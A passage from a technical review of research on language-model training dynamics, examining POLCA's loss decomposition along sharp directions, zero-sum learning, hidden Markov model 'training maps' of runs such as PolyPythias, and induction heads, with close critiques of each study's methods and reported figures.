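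Measuring the curvature separately for every token would take too much compute. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead multiply the average curvature by the ratio of the change in the token's slope to the change in the average slope. The change in the average slope is roughly the average curvature times the movement, so the averages nearly cancel. The result is close to the mean of the token's slopes at the two checkpoints, multiplied by the movement. In the example, the slope goes from −1 to −0.6, so the mean is −0.8, and −0.8 × 0.1 again gives −0.08. This is a cruder version of the correction in LCA, which also measures the slope halfway between the checkpoints.

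The correction seems to have made little difference. Kangaslahti and colleagues write that the curves with and without it are very similar, but their table gives a cosine similarity of 0.00055 and a distance of 0.99987, which would make the curves almost unrelated. The column headings are presumably swapped, in which case the cosine similarity is 0.99987.

Adding up a token's POLCA values from the start of training gives its projected loss along that direction. The curve starts at zero and falls when movement along the direction lowers the token's loss. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues drop the tokens whose projected loss rises overall, cluster the remaining curves with HDBSCAN, and treat the tokens in each cluster as sharing a skill.

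### Finding the carry in addition

They first tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer that learned to add two three-digit numbers. For 358 + 471, the model has to output the digits 0, 8, 2 and 9. The hundreds digit is 8 rather than 7 because the tens column carries a 1. Each answer digit therefore has two known labels, its position and whether it receives a carry.

The researchers trained the model for 10,000 steps and tracked 5,000 answer digits from 1,250 held-out problems. They report measuring the curves every 20 steps in the text, but every 5 steps in their table of settings.

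Clustering the exact losses largely recovered the digit positions, because the model learns them at different times, but it did not recover carrying. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured this by finding the cluster with the largest share of digits that receive a carry, a share they call carry homogeneity. They left out clusters made up mainly of carries into the thousands place, where the carry is the whole answer. The table also gives this cluster's recall (the share of all clustered carries that it contains) and the share of clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", a change that comes after the exact loss has levelled off.

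| Curves used for clustering | Best carry homogeneity | Recall | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0% |
| Squared slope along the 50 sharp directions | 0.664 | 0.947 | 28.4% |
| LCA on 50 single weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.948 | 0.767 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |
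| POLCA with 50 random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 30.4% |

If all digits are equally likely, 45% of sums carry into the tens place and 49.5% into the hundreds. The exact-loss score of 0.514 is barely above that, so those clusters contain almost no information about carrying. POLCA's best cluster consists almost entirely of carries, though it misses about a quarter of them.

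POLCA had more chances to find a good cluster because it produced a separate clustering for each direction, and its score is the highest from any of them. But luck can't account for a score of 0.973. The smallest cluster allowed was 150 digits, and a random group of that size would be more than 60% carries less than once in a thousand tries. The squared slopes also came from 50 directions and reached only 0.664.

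The step that drops tokens with a rising projected loss is harder to rule out as an explanation. If a hundreds column contains 3 and 4, the answer digit is 8 with a carry and 7 without. Until the model can detect carries, any change that makes 8 more likely helps in the first case and hurts in the second. Along a direction that mostly has this effect, the projected loss would fall for digits with a carry and rise for those without, so the filter would remove many of the digits without a carry before clustering. The filter removed 2,361 of the 5,000 digits on average. The remaining group could then consist largely of carries even if their losses fell at quite different times. Reporting the share of carries after the filter but before clustering would show how much the shape of the curves contributes.

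Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings to work well on this task, and picked the sharp directions over several alternatives for the same reason, so 0.973 is a best case. Ordinary text has no labels for tuning these choices or for identifying which of the many clusters is interesting.

### When a breakthrough counts as hidden

To date a breakthrough, Kangaslahti and colleagues look for the step *t* at which a curve *f* bends upward most:

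[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

They set Δ to 100 steps and use the *t* that makes this largest as the date. A cluster counts as having a hidden breakthrough if the average date of its members is later than step 1,000, roughly where the mean exact loss levels off.

The POLCA paper describes the formula's result as the start of the breakthrough. That would be right for a rising curve such as accuracy, but on a falling curve the formula finds the end. Suppose a projected loss is 0 at steps 900 and 1,000 and −2 at steps 1,100 and 1,200. The expression is −2 at step 1,000, where the fall begins, and +2 at step 1,100, where it stops, so the formula picks step 1,100. In a sudden fall the start and end are close together, but a slow decline that began well before step 1,000 could count as hidden because it ended after that step.

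The formula also returns a date for every curve, however gradual or noisy, because it requires no minimum drop. Averaging the dates can be misleading. If half of a cluster's members have their sharpest bend at step 200 and half at step 5,000, the average is 2,600 and the cluster counts as hidden, even though its members' losses did not change together.

Exact loss yielded no qualifying clusters, which was almost inevitable because the threshold marks the point where exact loss stops changing much. Random directions are a more informative comparison, and only 3.1% of clusters qualified there. If noise alone produced late dates, random directions should have produced many too.

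### Which ingredients matter

Random directions reached a carry homogeneity of 0.902, so the sharp directions aren't essential for finding carries. This is likely because tokens with similar gradients also have similar slopes along almost any direction. A curve made from hundreds of checkpoints preserves more of the gradients' similarity than a single measurement. Random directions also did better than LCA on 50 single weights, though those weights were chosen only for being the largest at the end of training. So using directions that spread across the network may matter more for finding carries than choosing the sharpest ones.

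Curvature matters much more for hidden breakthroughs, which appear in 35.5% of clusters with sharp directions and 3.1% with random ones. The sharp directions could be picking out late learning, or the difference could reflect when they were chosen. The researchers added a direction every 200 steps, so about 45 of the 50 come from after step 1,000. Each was the sharpest remaining direction at its checkpoint, and the loss may well move more along it around that time. Shuffling the checkpoints changes the order in which directions are added but still draws them from the same stretch of training, so it doesn't test this second explanation. Kangaslahti and colleagues caution that a direction's breakthroughs aren't directly tied to the checkpoint it came from. Repeating the analysis with directions taken only from the first 1,000 steps would show whether the late breakthroughs remain.

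Small differences in the table probably mean little. Leaving out the curvature term lowers the share of hidden breakthroughs from 35.5% to 30.7% and the best homogeneity from 0.973 to 0.948. If the curves with and without that term are as similar as the researchers write, the clustering must be sensitive to very slight changes in its input. Shuffling the checkpoints lowers the share of hidden breakthroughs by about as much, to 30.4%. The researchers report no second training run with a different random seed, so it is unclear how much these numbers vary by chance.

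### Grammatical patterns in Wikipedia text

To test the method on real language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and discarded 4 along which the average loss rose. They report taking a new direction every 750 steps in a run of 14,000 steps, but 30 directions would require 22,500 steps, so one of the three reported numbers must be wrong.

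They labelled the clusters by part of speech. For the predicted token and each of the three before it, they found the smallest set of tags, such as noun or punctuation, that covered 70% of the cluster. A label counted as simple if it had at most two tags. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. They then refined the labels by reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster.

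One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases in apposition, which rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The projected losses of some clusters changed suddenly while the exact losses of the same tokens fell smoothly. When the researchers clustered the exact losses instead, they saw breakthroughs only very early in training.

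The figure of 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how many random directions would pass. A direction needs only one suitable cluster, and a cluster of tokens that always follow a comma gets a simple label whether or not the model has a mechanism for what comes after commas. They also didn't run the checks for artefacts described earlier, such as assigning new tokens to the clusters and testing the labels on them. The labels can also miss real skills, because part-of-speech tags can't describe a skill such as recalling a date or keeping track of who is speaking. The researchers think the unlabelled clusters probably include some they would recognise.

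### Groups that move in opposite directions

A second cluster along the same direction contained similar noun phrases that were not in apposition, such as items in a list. Its projected loss rose when the apposition cluster's fell. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that such movements reflect competing skills.

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) had described this pattern in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*. (Elan Rosenfeld is an author of both papers.) They trained image classifiers and, at each step, picked out the images whose losses had risen or fallen the most. Many fell into recognisable pairs of groups, such as planes against a blue sky and other things against a blue sky.

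A network that can't yet recognise the shape of a plane can still detect sky, and predicting "plane" for any image with sky is a useful shortcut. If a training step strengthens the shortcut, the loss falls on images of planes and rises on images of birds. The next step weakens it, so the loss falls on the birds and rises on the planes. The weights oscillate along the direction in weight space that controls the shortcut, and the swings grow as the network becomes more sensitive to that direction. The average loss barely changes at first because few images are affected. Eventually it spikes, and the network comes to rely less on the sky.

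Rosenfeld and Risteski found similar pairs in text when they trained GPT-2 on web pages. After a colon, the next token is often either a line break or "the". A closing quotation mark may come before or after the full stop. If a training step changes the model's probabilities after a colon from 50% each to 60% for a line break and 40% for "the", the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51 nats where a line break follows and rises to 0.92 nats where "the" follows. If the two are equally common, the mean loss rises by only 0.02 nats.

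Here the losses within each group move exactly together because the model has shifted its guess, even though it hasn't learned to tell the cases apart. This is a serious problem for the assumption that tokens whose losses change together along one direction share a newly acquired skill. The clusters of noun phrases might show the model learning to recognise apposition, but they could equally reflect fluctuations in its predictions of what usually follows a comma.

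Kangaslahti and colleagues observe that loss generally falls more in one cluster than it rises in the opposite cluster. This may not indicate lasting progress, because they had already removed every token whose projected loss rose overall, which excluded the tokens that the movement hurt most. A better test would keep those tokens and check whether the losses of both clusters end lower than they began.

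Rosenfeld and Risteski found that the losses of examples in opposing groups curve far more along the sharpest direction than those of random examples, so POLCA is especially likely to pick up these groups. They also found that any given step raised the loss on about half of all training images, so smaller swings of the same kind seem to affect most of the data.

### When gains and losses cancel

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this cancels out in language models, in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and compared each token's loss at one step with its loss at twice that step. Their measure of destructive interference is

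*D* = 1 − |Σ Δℓ<sub>i</sub>| / Σ |Δℓ<sub>i</sub>|

where Δℓ<sub>i</sub> is the change in the loss on token *i*. If every loss moves the same way, *D* is 0, and if rises and falls cancel completely, it is 1. In the colon example it is 0.90. The change in the mean loss is then *M*(1 − *D*), where *M* is the average size of the changes regardless of sign.

In all their models, the mean loss fell quickly at first, but the decline slowed abruptly at around step 5,000. Over that period *D* rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself slows progress by a factor of ten. *M* fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which slows it by a factor of only 1.5. The losses on single tokens were still changing substantially, but nearly all of the change cancelled out. When *D* is 0.95, 100 nats of change consist of 52.5 nats of improvement and 47.5 of deterioration. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning.

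They trace it to the gradients, which pointed in increasingly opposed directions for different tokens after the slowdown. In that phase, a linear approximation based on each token's gradient predicted the change in its loss almost perfectly. The effect was weaker in larger models, perhaps because they have more weights that the tokens' gradients still push in the same direction. After the slowdown, doubling the number of training steps reduced the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest.

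This doesn't fully match the bouncing account. If the optimiser were overshooting narrow valleys, the loss should curve sharply along its steps, but Mircea and colleagues found that this curvature peaked before the slowdown and then declined. They also found less cancellation when they compared steps further apart, so some of the opposing changes reverse later. Tokens can evidently compete for the same weights with or without large oscillations.

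Because of zero-sum learning, much of the change in token losses that POLCA finds beneath a flat average loss may come from trade-offs between tokens rather than new abilities.

### Do models learn along the sharpest directions?

Several studies cast doubt on the idea that learning happens in sharp directions. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) found that the training loss of partly trained image classifiers stopped falling when further updates were restricted to the sharpest directions, but fell as in ordinary training when updates left those directions out. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same result for training in which several machines update their own copies of a network and periodically combine them. *BSFA* (2025) concludes that movement in the sharp directions mainly affects training stability,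 while movement in the others drives learning.

This is compatible with the finding that gradients lie mostly in the sharp directions. The walls of a narrow valley are much steeper than its floor, so the gradient points mostly across the valley, even though lasting progress comes from moving along the floor.

Kangaslahti and colleagues accept that the sharpest directions probably reflect oscillation. They hope to get past these by adding directions throughout training and discarding those along which the average loss rises. However, they add only one direction per checkpoint, always the sharpest one left, and they discarded only 4 of the 30 directions in the Wikipedia experiment.

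If the weights had been on opposite sides of a valley at successive checkpoints, the curvature term would have cancelled most of the apparent progress, as it does for the loss ½*w*². In the addition experiment, that term hardly changed the curves, assuming the headings were swapped, so the falls POLCA found there are probably not an illusion caused by crossing a valley. Sharp directions may also contribute little to the average loss but a lot to the loss on small groups of tokens. The studies of image classifiers measured only the whole network's performance, so they couldn't have detected this.

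### Testing a direction directly

Kangaslahti and colleagues present the decomposition as a way to find where in the weights a breakthrough happened and so identify its mechanism. But they don't examine which layers or attention heads the carry direction involves, or test how changing the weights along any direction affects the model's answers.

A simple test would take the finished addition model and undo its movement along the carry direction and nothing else. If the model then got carries wrong but still answered correctly where there was no carry, the direction would matter specifically for carrying. If both suffered equally, or neither did, the cluster would be a pattern in the curves with no special role in the computation. Undoing the same amount of movement along random directions would provide a baseline. Rosser ran a similar test on gradient atoms and found that a group's coherence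 poorly predicted its effect on behaviour, so a homogeneity of 0.973 does not guarantee that the carry direction would pass.

POLCA is harder to use on larger models. Each direction has an entry for every weight, so 50 directions for a model with a billion parameters would take up 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Finding sharp directions also takes more compute, and wider gaps between checkpoints would make slope-based estimates less accurate. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest using directions that take less compute to find, since even random ones revealed the carries. But random directions revealed hardly any of the hidden breakthroughs that the method is mainly meant to find.

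Another option is to start from a known concept, as Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) do in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, using Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They train a simple classifier to predict a concept, such as part of speech, from a model's internal activity, and take the directions that the classifier relies on. They measure what share of the squared gradient of the loss lies in those directions, compared with the same number of random directions, and subtract the result for a classifier trained on random labels. The difference, which they call Concept Energy, shows how strongly the loss depends on that concept at a given checkpoint. For some of the 12 concepts they tested, it rose more than once during training. The random labels provide a control that POLCA lacks, but the method can find only concepts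 that a researcher has chosen in advance. Its directions also lie in the model's activity rather than its weights, so it doesn't show which weight changes reduced the loss.

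## Hidden Markov models of whole training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can learn the same task thousands of steps apart. To find out why, Hu and colleagues compared the sequences of latent states inferred from each run's weights. The method doesn't require choosing examples or directions in weight space, and one analysis can cover dozens of runs.

### Inferring states from noisy readings

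A hidden Markov model assumes that a sequence of readings comes from a process that is always in one of a few states. It consists of:

- starting probabilities, the chance of beginning in each state;
- transition probabilities, the chance of moving to each state, or staying put, before the next reading, which depend only on the current state;
- emission distributions, which describe the readings that each state tends to produce.

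In a Gaussian hidden Markov model, the emission distributions are bell curves, each with its own mean and spread.

Suppose that state A produces readings with a mean of 1 and state B readings with a mean of −1, both with a variance of 1. The process is equally likely to start in either state, and at each step it has a 0.9 chance of staying where it is. An observer sees the readings 1.2, 0.9, −0.1 and −1.1 and has to infer the states. The log-likelihood of each possible path is the sum of two parts, one for how well the states fit the readings and one for the transitions. Without the constants that all paths share, the three best paths score as follows:

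| Path | Fit to readings | Transitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | −0.44 | −2.51 | −2.95 |
| A, A, A, B | −0.64 | −2.51 | −3.15 |
| A, A, A, A | −2.84 | −0.32 | −3.15 |

The best path is A, A, B, B, but it scores only 0.2 higher than A, A, A, A. Assigning the last two readings to B improves the fit by 2.4, and the penalty for switching is 2.2. If the chance of staying were 0.95, the penalty would be 2.9 and the best path would be A, A, A, A.

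The most likely path has a probability of only about 34%. It assigns the third reading to state B, but across all possible paths that reading is slightly more likely to have come from state A (56%). A chart that shows one state per reading does not show this uncertainty.

In practice, researchers don't know the means, spreads or probabilities, so they estimate them with the Baum-Welch algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess and calculates the probability that each reading came from each state. It then uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the means, spreads and transition probabilities, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. In the example, the third reading would get a weight of 0.44 in B's new mean and 0.56 in A's.

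Researchers also have to choose the number of states. Extra states nearly always improve the fit, so they often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

BIC = −2 log *L* + *p* log *T*

Here *L* is the likelihood of the readings under the fitted model, *p* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of readings. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. If each reading consists of 14 measurements and the model estimates every covariance between them, going from five states to six adds 130 parameters. With 10,000 readings, the log-likelihood would have to rise by about 600 for the six-state model to have the lower BIC.

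### From weights to a training map

Hu and colleagues trained networks on two artificial tasks (modular addition and sparse parity) and two image datasets (CIFAR-100 and MNIST), using 40 random seeds for each task. They computed 14 statistics at each checkpoint. Nine of these describe the distribution of the weights and biases, including measures of their overall size, variance and sparsity. The other five describe the weight matrices as functions, and include a measure of the most a matrix can stretch a vector.

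Hu and colleagues rescaled each statistic within each run to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A state therefore describes a checkpoint relative to the rest of its own run, and two networks can be in the same state even if one has much larger weights. They then fitted one hidden Markov model to all the runs on a task, choosing the number of states by BIC on a held-out fifth of the runs.

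They call the result a training map, a diagram with a circle for each state and an arrow for each move that at least one run made. They label each arrow with the three statistics that most influence the assignment to the new state, and how much the average of each differs between the two states. These labels explain how the statistical model recognises a state, but they may explain little about why the network's behaviour changed.

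### Fast and slow routes to generalisation

In the modular addition task, a one-layer transformer had to add two numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of all possible pairs. Networks often "grok" this task, meaning that they first memorise the training examples and only much later start to answer unseen problems correctly. Their internals may already be changing while the loss on unseen problems is still high.

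All 40 runs began in state 1, where the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on unseen problems rose, so this state covers memorisation. They reached a low loss on unseen problems in state 3. Hu and colleagues describe three routes between the two:

| Route | Change in weight norm on leaving state 1, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | −1.68 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | −0.59 |
| 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | −2.08 |

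The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights. Of the three runs Hu and colleagues show, the one on the direct route converged first and the one on the longest route last. They conclude that networks generalise soonest if their weights shrink by the right amount just after memorisation. Judging by the state averages, the norm on the longest route fell by 2.08, rose by 1.49 and fell again by 1.09.

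Hu and colleagues didn't manipulate the norm, so the right amount of shrinkage could be a result of fast learning rather than its cause. They cite earlier experiments that removed the delay by holding the norm fixed, which makes it more plausible that the norm plays a causal role. In the sparse parity task, where the answer depends on 3 of 40 bits, the norm fell early in the fast runs and rose at first in the slow ones.

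To identify the states associated with slow learning, they used linear regression to predict each run's convergence time from the share of its checkpoints that fell in each state. Convergence time is when accuracy on unseen examples first passes a threshold (90% for modular addition). They define a detour state as one that some runs skip on the way to convergence and that has a positive coefficient, meaning that runs that spend longer in it tend to converge later. In modular addition, states 2 and 5 are detours. State 1 also has a positive coefficient but isn't a detour, because every run starts there.

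| Task | States | Forks in the map | *R*² for convergence time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | Yes | 0.977 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | No | 0.514 |
| Sparse parity | 6 | Yes | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | No | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | Yes | 0.905 |
| MNIST | 6 | No | 0.049 |

*R*² is the fraction of the variation in convergence time that the regression explains. With 40 runs and five states, it would average about 0.10 even if the state shares were unrelated to convergence time, so the 0.094 for standard CIFAR-100 is no better than chance.

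The high values are less impressive than they look. In modular addition, the coefficients for states 1, 2 and 5, which lie on the routes to state 3, are 0.98, 1.19 and 0.95, while those for the other three states are between −0.20 and 0.18, so the regression roughly adds up the time each run spent before state 3. Since the runs reach a low loss in state 3, that sum is nearly the convergence time, and any optional state on the way there would tend to get a positive coefficient. The regression also uses the whole run, including the part after convergence, and Hu and colleagues say that it isn't a forecast.

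### Adding and removing forks

Forks in a training map depend on how a network is trained as well as on the task. On CIFAR-100, all 40 runs of a standard image classifier passed through the same states in the same order. Hu and colleagues then removed batch normalisation, which keeps the scale of a network's activity steady, and residual connections, which let signals bypass layers. The new map forked right after the first state. The 29 runs that took one branch converged after 3,530 steps on average, and the 12 that took the other converged after 7,260. (The counts add up to more than 40 because a run could take both.) This is stronger evidence of a detour than the regression, because the fork comes before the outcome, but the slow state may be a sign that a run has stalled rather than the cause.

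For modular addition they did the reverse, adding layer normalisation and cutting the batch size from 2,048 examples to 256. The networks converged about 30 times faster, the gap between memorisation and generalisation became much smaller, and the map became a single line of three states with no detours. Hu and colleagues changed both settings at once, so it isn't clear which mattered more. If they measured the speed-up in passes through the data, smaller batches would explain part of it, because each pass would contain about 15 weight updates instead of 2.

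### Phases in language-model pretraining

Hu and colleagues also applied the method to five published training runs of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The map forked because the average weight moved one way in two runs and the opposite way in the other three, before settling at about the same value in all five. The pretraining loss fell at nearly the same rate in every run. The method can therefore detect differences between networks that don't show up in the mean loss, but nobody has established whether this difference affects what the models can do.

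Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *PolyPythias*. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds per size. Including the originals, this gave ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints. They fitted a five-state hidden Markov model for each size, using the same kind of weight statistics.

In 48 of the 50 runs, the models passed through the states in a fixed order without going back. The averages below leave out the two exceptions:

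| Model size | First transition (step) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

In the four smaller model sizes, transitions came at similar steps regardless of the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues place the second and third transitions before step 10,000 in their text, which contradicts these averages.

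The two exceptions were 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked during training and whose accuracy dropped. Both entered the third state too early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later returned to an earlier state. They departed from the normal sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped, which suggests that the map could give early warning. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

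The map predicted final accuracy only at 410 million parameters, with an *R*² of 0.99. Two of the ten runs at that size failed and took an unusual route, so the regression mainly had to separate those two from the other eight. At the smaller sizes, *R*² ranged from 0.03 to 0.75, and chance alone gives about 0.44 with ten runs and five states. Hidden Markov models fitted to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter models also worked on the 410-million-parameter runs, with an *R*² of 0.96 or 0.97, so the states describe something that carries over between model sizes.

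Separately, van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on benchmarks and trained simple classifiers to detect linguistic information in the models' internal activity. Both measures began to improve around step 1,000. They call steps 1,000 to 10,000 the initial learning phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the critical phase. In the four smaller sizes, the first transition falls within the initial phase. Earlier work they cite found that induction heads and several other known circuits form in Pythia models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000.

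The timing of the first transition doesn't establish that it marks the formation of circuits, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also stops rising and begins to fall at around step 2,000. In the 160-million-parameter models, the first transition came at exactly that step in every run. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge that early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to reveal a connection with circuits, and they suggest intervening in training instead. If the timing of neither event varies between runs, researchers can't check whether the two vary together.

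### The same states under different data orders

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same text in random order and in three sorted orders: by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, and by the variety of verbs. They then fitted a single hidden Markov model to the 14-million-parameter model's runs under all four orders. Among the candidates with 1 to 20 states, the one with five had the best BIC.

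The models went through the same sequence of states regardless of data order, but spent different amounts of time in each. Models trained on text sorted by word frequency stayed longer in state P2, and those trained on the other two sorted orders stayed longer in P3. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that reordering the data changes how long each phase lasts but does not create new ones, at least when the statistical model has five states.

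The models went through the same sequence but ended up with different skills. On test items about superlative quantifiers such as "at least", the 14-million-parameter model trained in random order was right 62% of the time, compared with 26% to 36% for the models trained on sorted text. Another test used pairs of sentences in which one sentence misuses "who" or "what", as in "Joel discovered what Patricia might take the vase". The model trained in order of verb variety picked the grammatical sentence 55% of the time, compared with 42% for the one trained in random order. These differences varied with model size.

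The map also did not show a change in the weights. Late in training, the readout of small models trained in random order deteriorated as a few directions came to dominate it, while the readouts of models trained on sorted text stayed in better condition. Statistics averaged over every matrix in the network may be too coarse to reveal a problem in one of them.

Differences in the time spent in each state may also reflect the source of the text more than its difficulty, because sorting by word frequency put more computer code early in training and more general web text late. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) describes a precedent, a hidden Markov model fitted to the weights of separate classifiers, each trained on a successive period of Reddit posts or Yelp reviews. The states tended to change when the mix of categories in the data changed. When a classifier trained in one state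 was tested on data from another, its performance depended more on the difference in category mix than on the distance between the weights.

### Real phases or slices of a steady drift?

Like k-means, a hidden Markov model can find groups where none exist. For example, if a single weight statistic rises in a straight line over 100 checkpoints, one state has to cover the whole range, while two states can each cover half. This halves the spread around each state's mean, which raises the log-likelihood by log 2, or 0.69, per checkpoint. After subtracting the log-likelihood lost to one switch between states, the total gain is about 64. A gain of about 12 is enough to offset BIC's penalty for the extra parameters, so BIC is lower with two states than with one. It is lowest with four, even though the line has no phases.

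Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, describe the same problem in studies of animal movement. When the data contain structure that the statistical model doesn't allow for, such as a change over time, extra states absorb it and BIC tends to choose too many states. They doubt that any automatic rule can fix this, and recommend also checking the model's fit and using knowledge of the subject.

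The 14-million-parameter PolyPythias runs look much like steady drift. After the first transition at step 5,000, the remaining states last about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. Real phases could produce these nearly equal lengths, but so could dividing a gradual change into equal slices. The timing is also more regular than a hidden Markov model assumes. If the chance of leaving a state is constant, the spread in its duration should be about as large as the average duration, or about 33,000 steps. Across seeds, the time of the second transition varied by only about 3,500 steps. The shared learning-rate schedule may have determined the timing in every run.

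A hidden Markov model may find the same states in every training run even if training has no discrete stages. Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé (2025), in *A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems*, fitted hidden Markov models to simulated systems that change continuously. The states often reflected the measurement procedure more than the system, and changing how they collected the data could produce intermediate states that were reproducible but misleading. In training runs, checkpoint spacing is part of the measurement procedure, so refitting the model with different spacing would be a useful check.

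A comparison with equal slices of the timeline would test the states more directly. Guan made one for the classifiers trained on different periods. On Reddit posts, the classifiers scored 0.109 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on data from periods in the same state than on data from other states. When Guan cut the timeline into the same number of equal blocks, the advantage was 0.104. On Yelp reviews, the advantage was 0.018 with the fitted states and 0.017 with equal blocks. The fitted boundaries were slightly better, but most of the advantage came from grouping neighbouring periods. Hu and colleagues compared their model with k-means and with a hidden Markov model of the weight norm alone, and both needed more states on every task, but neither comparison tests whether the boundaries are better than equal slices.

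Forks are harder to explain as a steady drift, because a gradual change common to all runs would take every run through the same states in the same order, however many states the hidden Markov model used. The detours in modular addition and the two failed Pythia runs are therefore better evidence of distinct states than the orderly sequences in the other runs.

### What losses on groups of tokens would add

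Even if the states are real phases, measurements of the whole network don't identify the skill behind a transition. The same increase in weight norm could accompany the learning of grammar, facts or both. Stages inferred from the geometry of the loss landscape don't identify the skill either, because that geometry is also measured for the whole network.

Researchers could narrow down what changed at a transition by using the mean losses of separate groups of tokens as the observations. If the groups are closing brackets, names of months and repeated phrases, and their average losses are 5, 4 and 3 nats in one state and 5, 1 and 3 in the next, the transition marks when the network improved on names of months but not on the other two groups. Researchers could also include weight statistics for each layer to find roughly where in the network the change occurred. For a 12-layer model, however,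 14 statistics per layer make 168 measurements per checkpoint, with more than 14,000 variances and covariances to estimate for each state, so they would have to use fewer statistics or ignore most of the covariances.

A single sequence of states also suits skills that models always learn in the same order. Ten groups of tokens, each either learned or not, would then need only eleven states, but they could need up to 1,024 if the order varied. Researchers could avoid this by giving each group its own two-state model. They could then compare that model's fit with that of a smooth curve to see whether the group's loss falls in a step.

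No published study appears to have fitted a hidden Markov model to the losses of separate groups of tokens, but the public PolyPythias checkpoints would make a good test. Researchers could measure token losses in the two failed runs just before and after each returned to an earlier state. If the losses rose mainly on a few groups, the return would correspond to the loss of particular skills. If they rose about equally on all groups, the return would look more like general damage to the network.

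## Induction heads and syntactic attention: known circuits seen in token losses

When a language model learns to copy repeated text, its token losses, its average loss and the behaviour of particular attention heads all change within a short stretch of training. This is one of the few cases in which researchers can check whether a new circuit caused a shared fall in loss. Another involves attention heads that link words by grammar. In both cases, researchers measured the attention heads directly at many checkpoints, rather than inferring states from statistics of the whole network.

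### How an induction circuit copies

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then some other material, then A again. A good guess for the next token is B. An induction circuit makes that guess with two attention heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B then also holds a record that A came before it.
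2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose record matches A. It finds the position of B and raises B's score as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Implementing it normally takes two layers, because a single head compares the current token only with each earlier token, and B itself contains no information about what came before it.

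Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed this circuit through the training of 34 language models. They identified induction heads by showing each model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that knowledge of ordinary text couldn't help. An induction head has to attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that token's logit. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to that token.

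In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes a test of this simple account. His team replaced each head's attention in a two-layer model with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from removing the head this repaired. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token repaired 99% of the damage. For the induction head, a simple rule that matches one token repaired about 65%, and matching two tokens repaired another 10%. These rules therefore leave about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

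### A bump in the average loss

Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" for any improvement in prediction that comes from having more preceding text. They measure it as

score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token

averaged over many texts. If the loss is 3.5 nats on the 50th token and 3.1 on the 500th, the score is −0.4, and a more negative score means more in-context learning.

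In every model with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the smallest models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the average loss briefly fell faster, leaving a bump in the curve. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change, and a one-layer model showed no sign of it.

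After the phase change the score hardly moved, and it was about the same in models with 13 million and 13 billion parameters. Models with the same score can still differ in how well they use context. A larger model with losses of 2.5 and 2.1 nats would also score −0.4, and large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score doesn't measure. The mechanism behind a constant score could also change.

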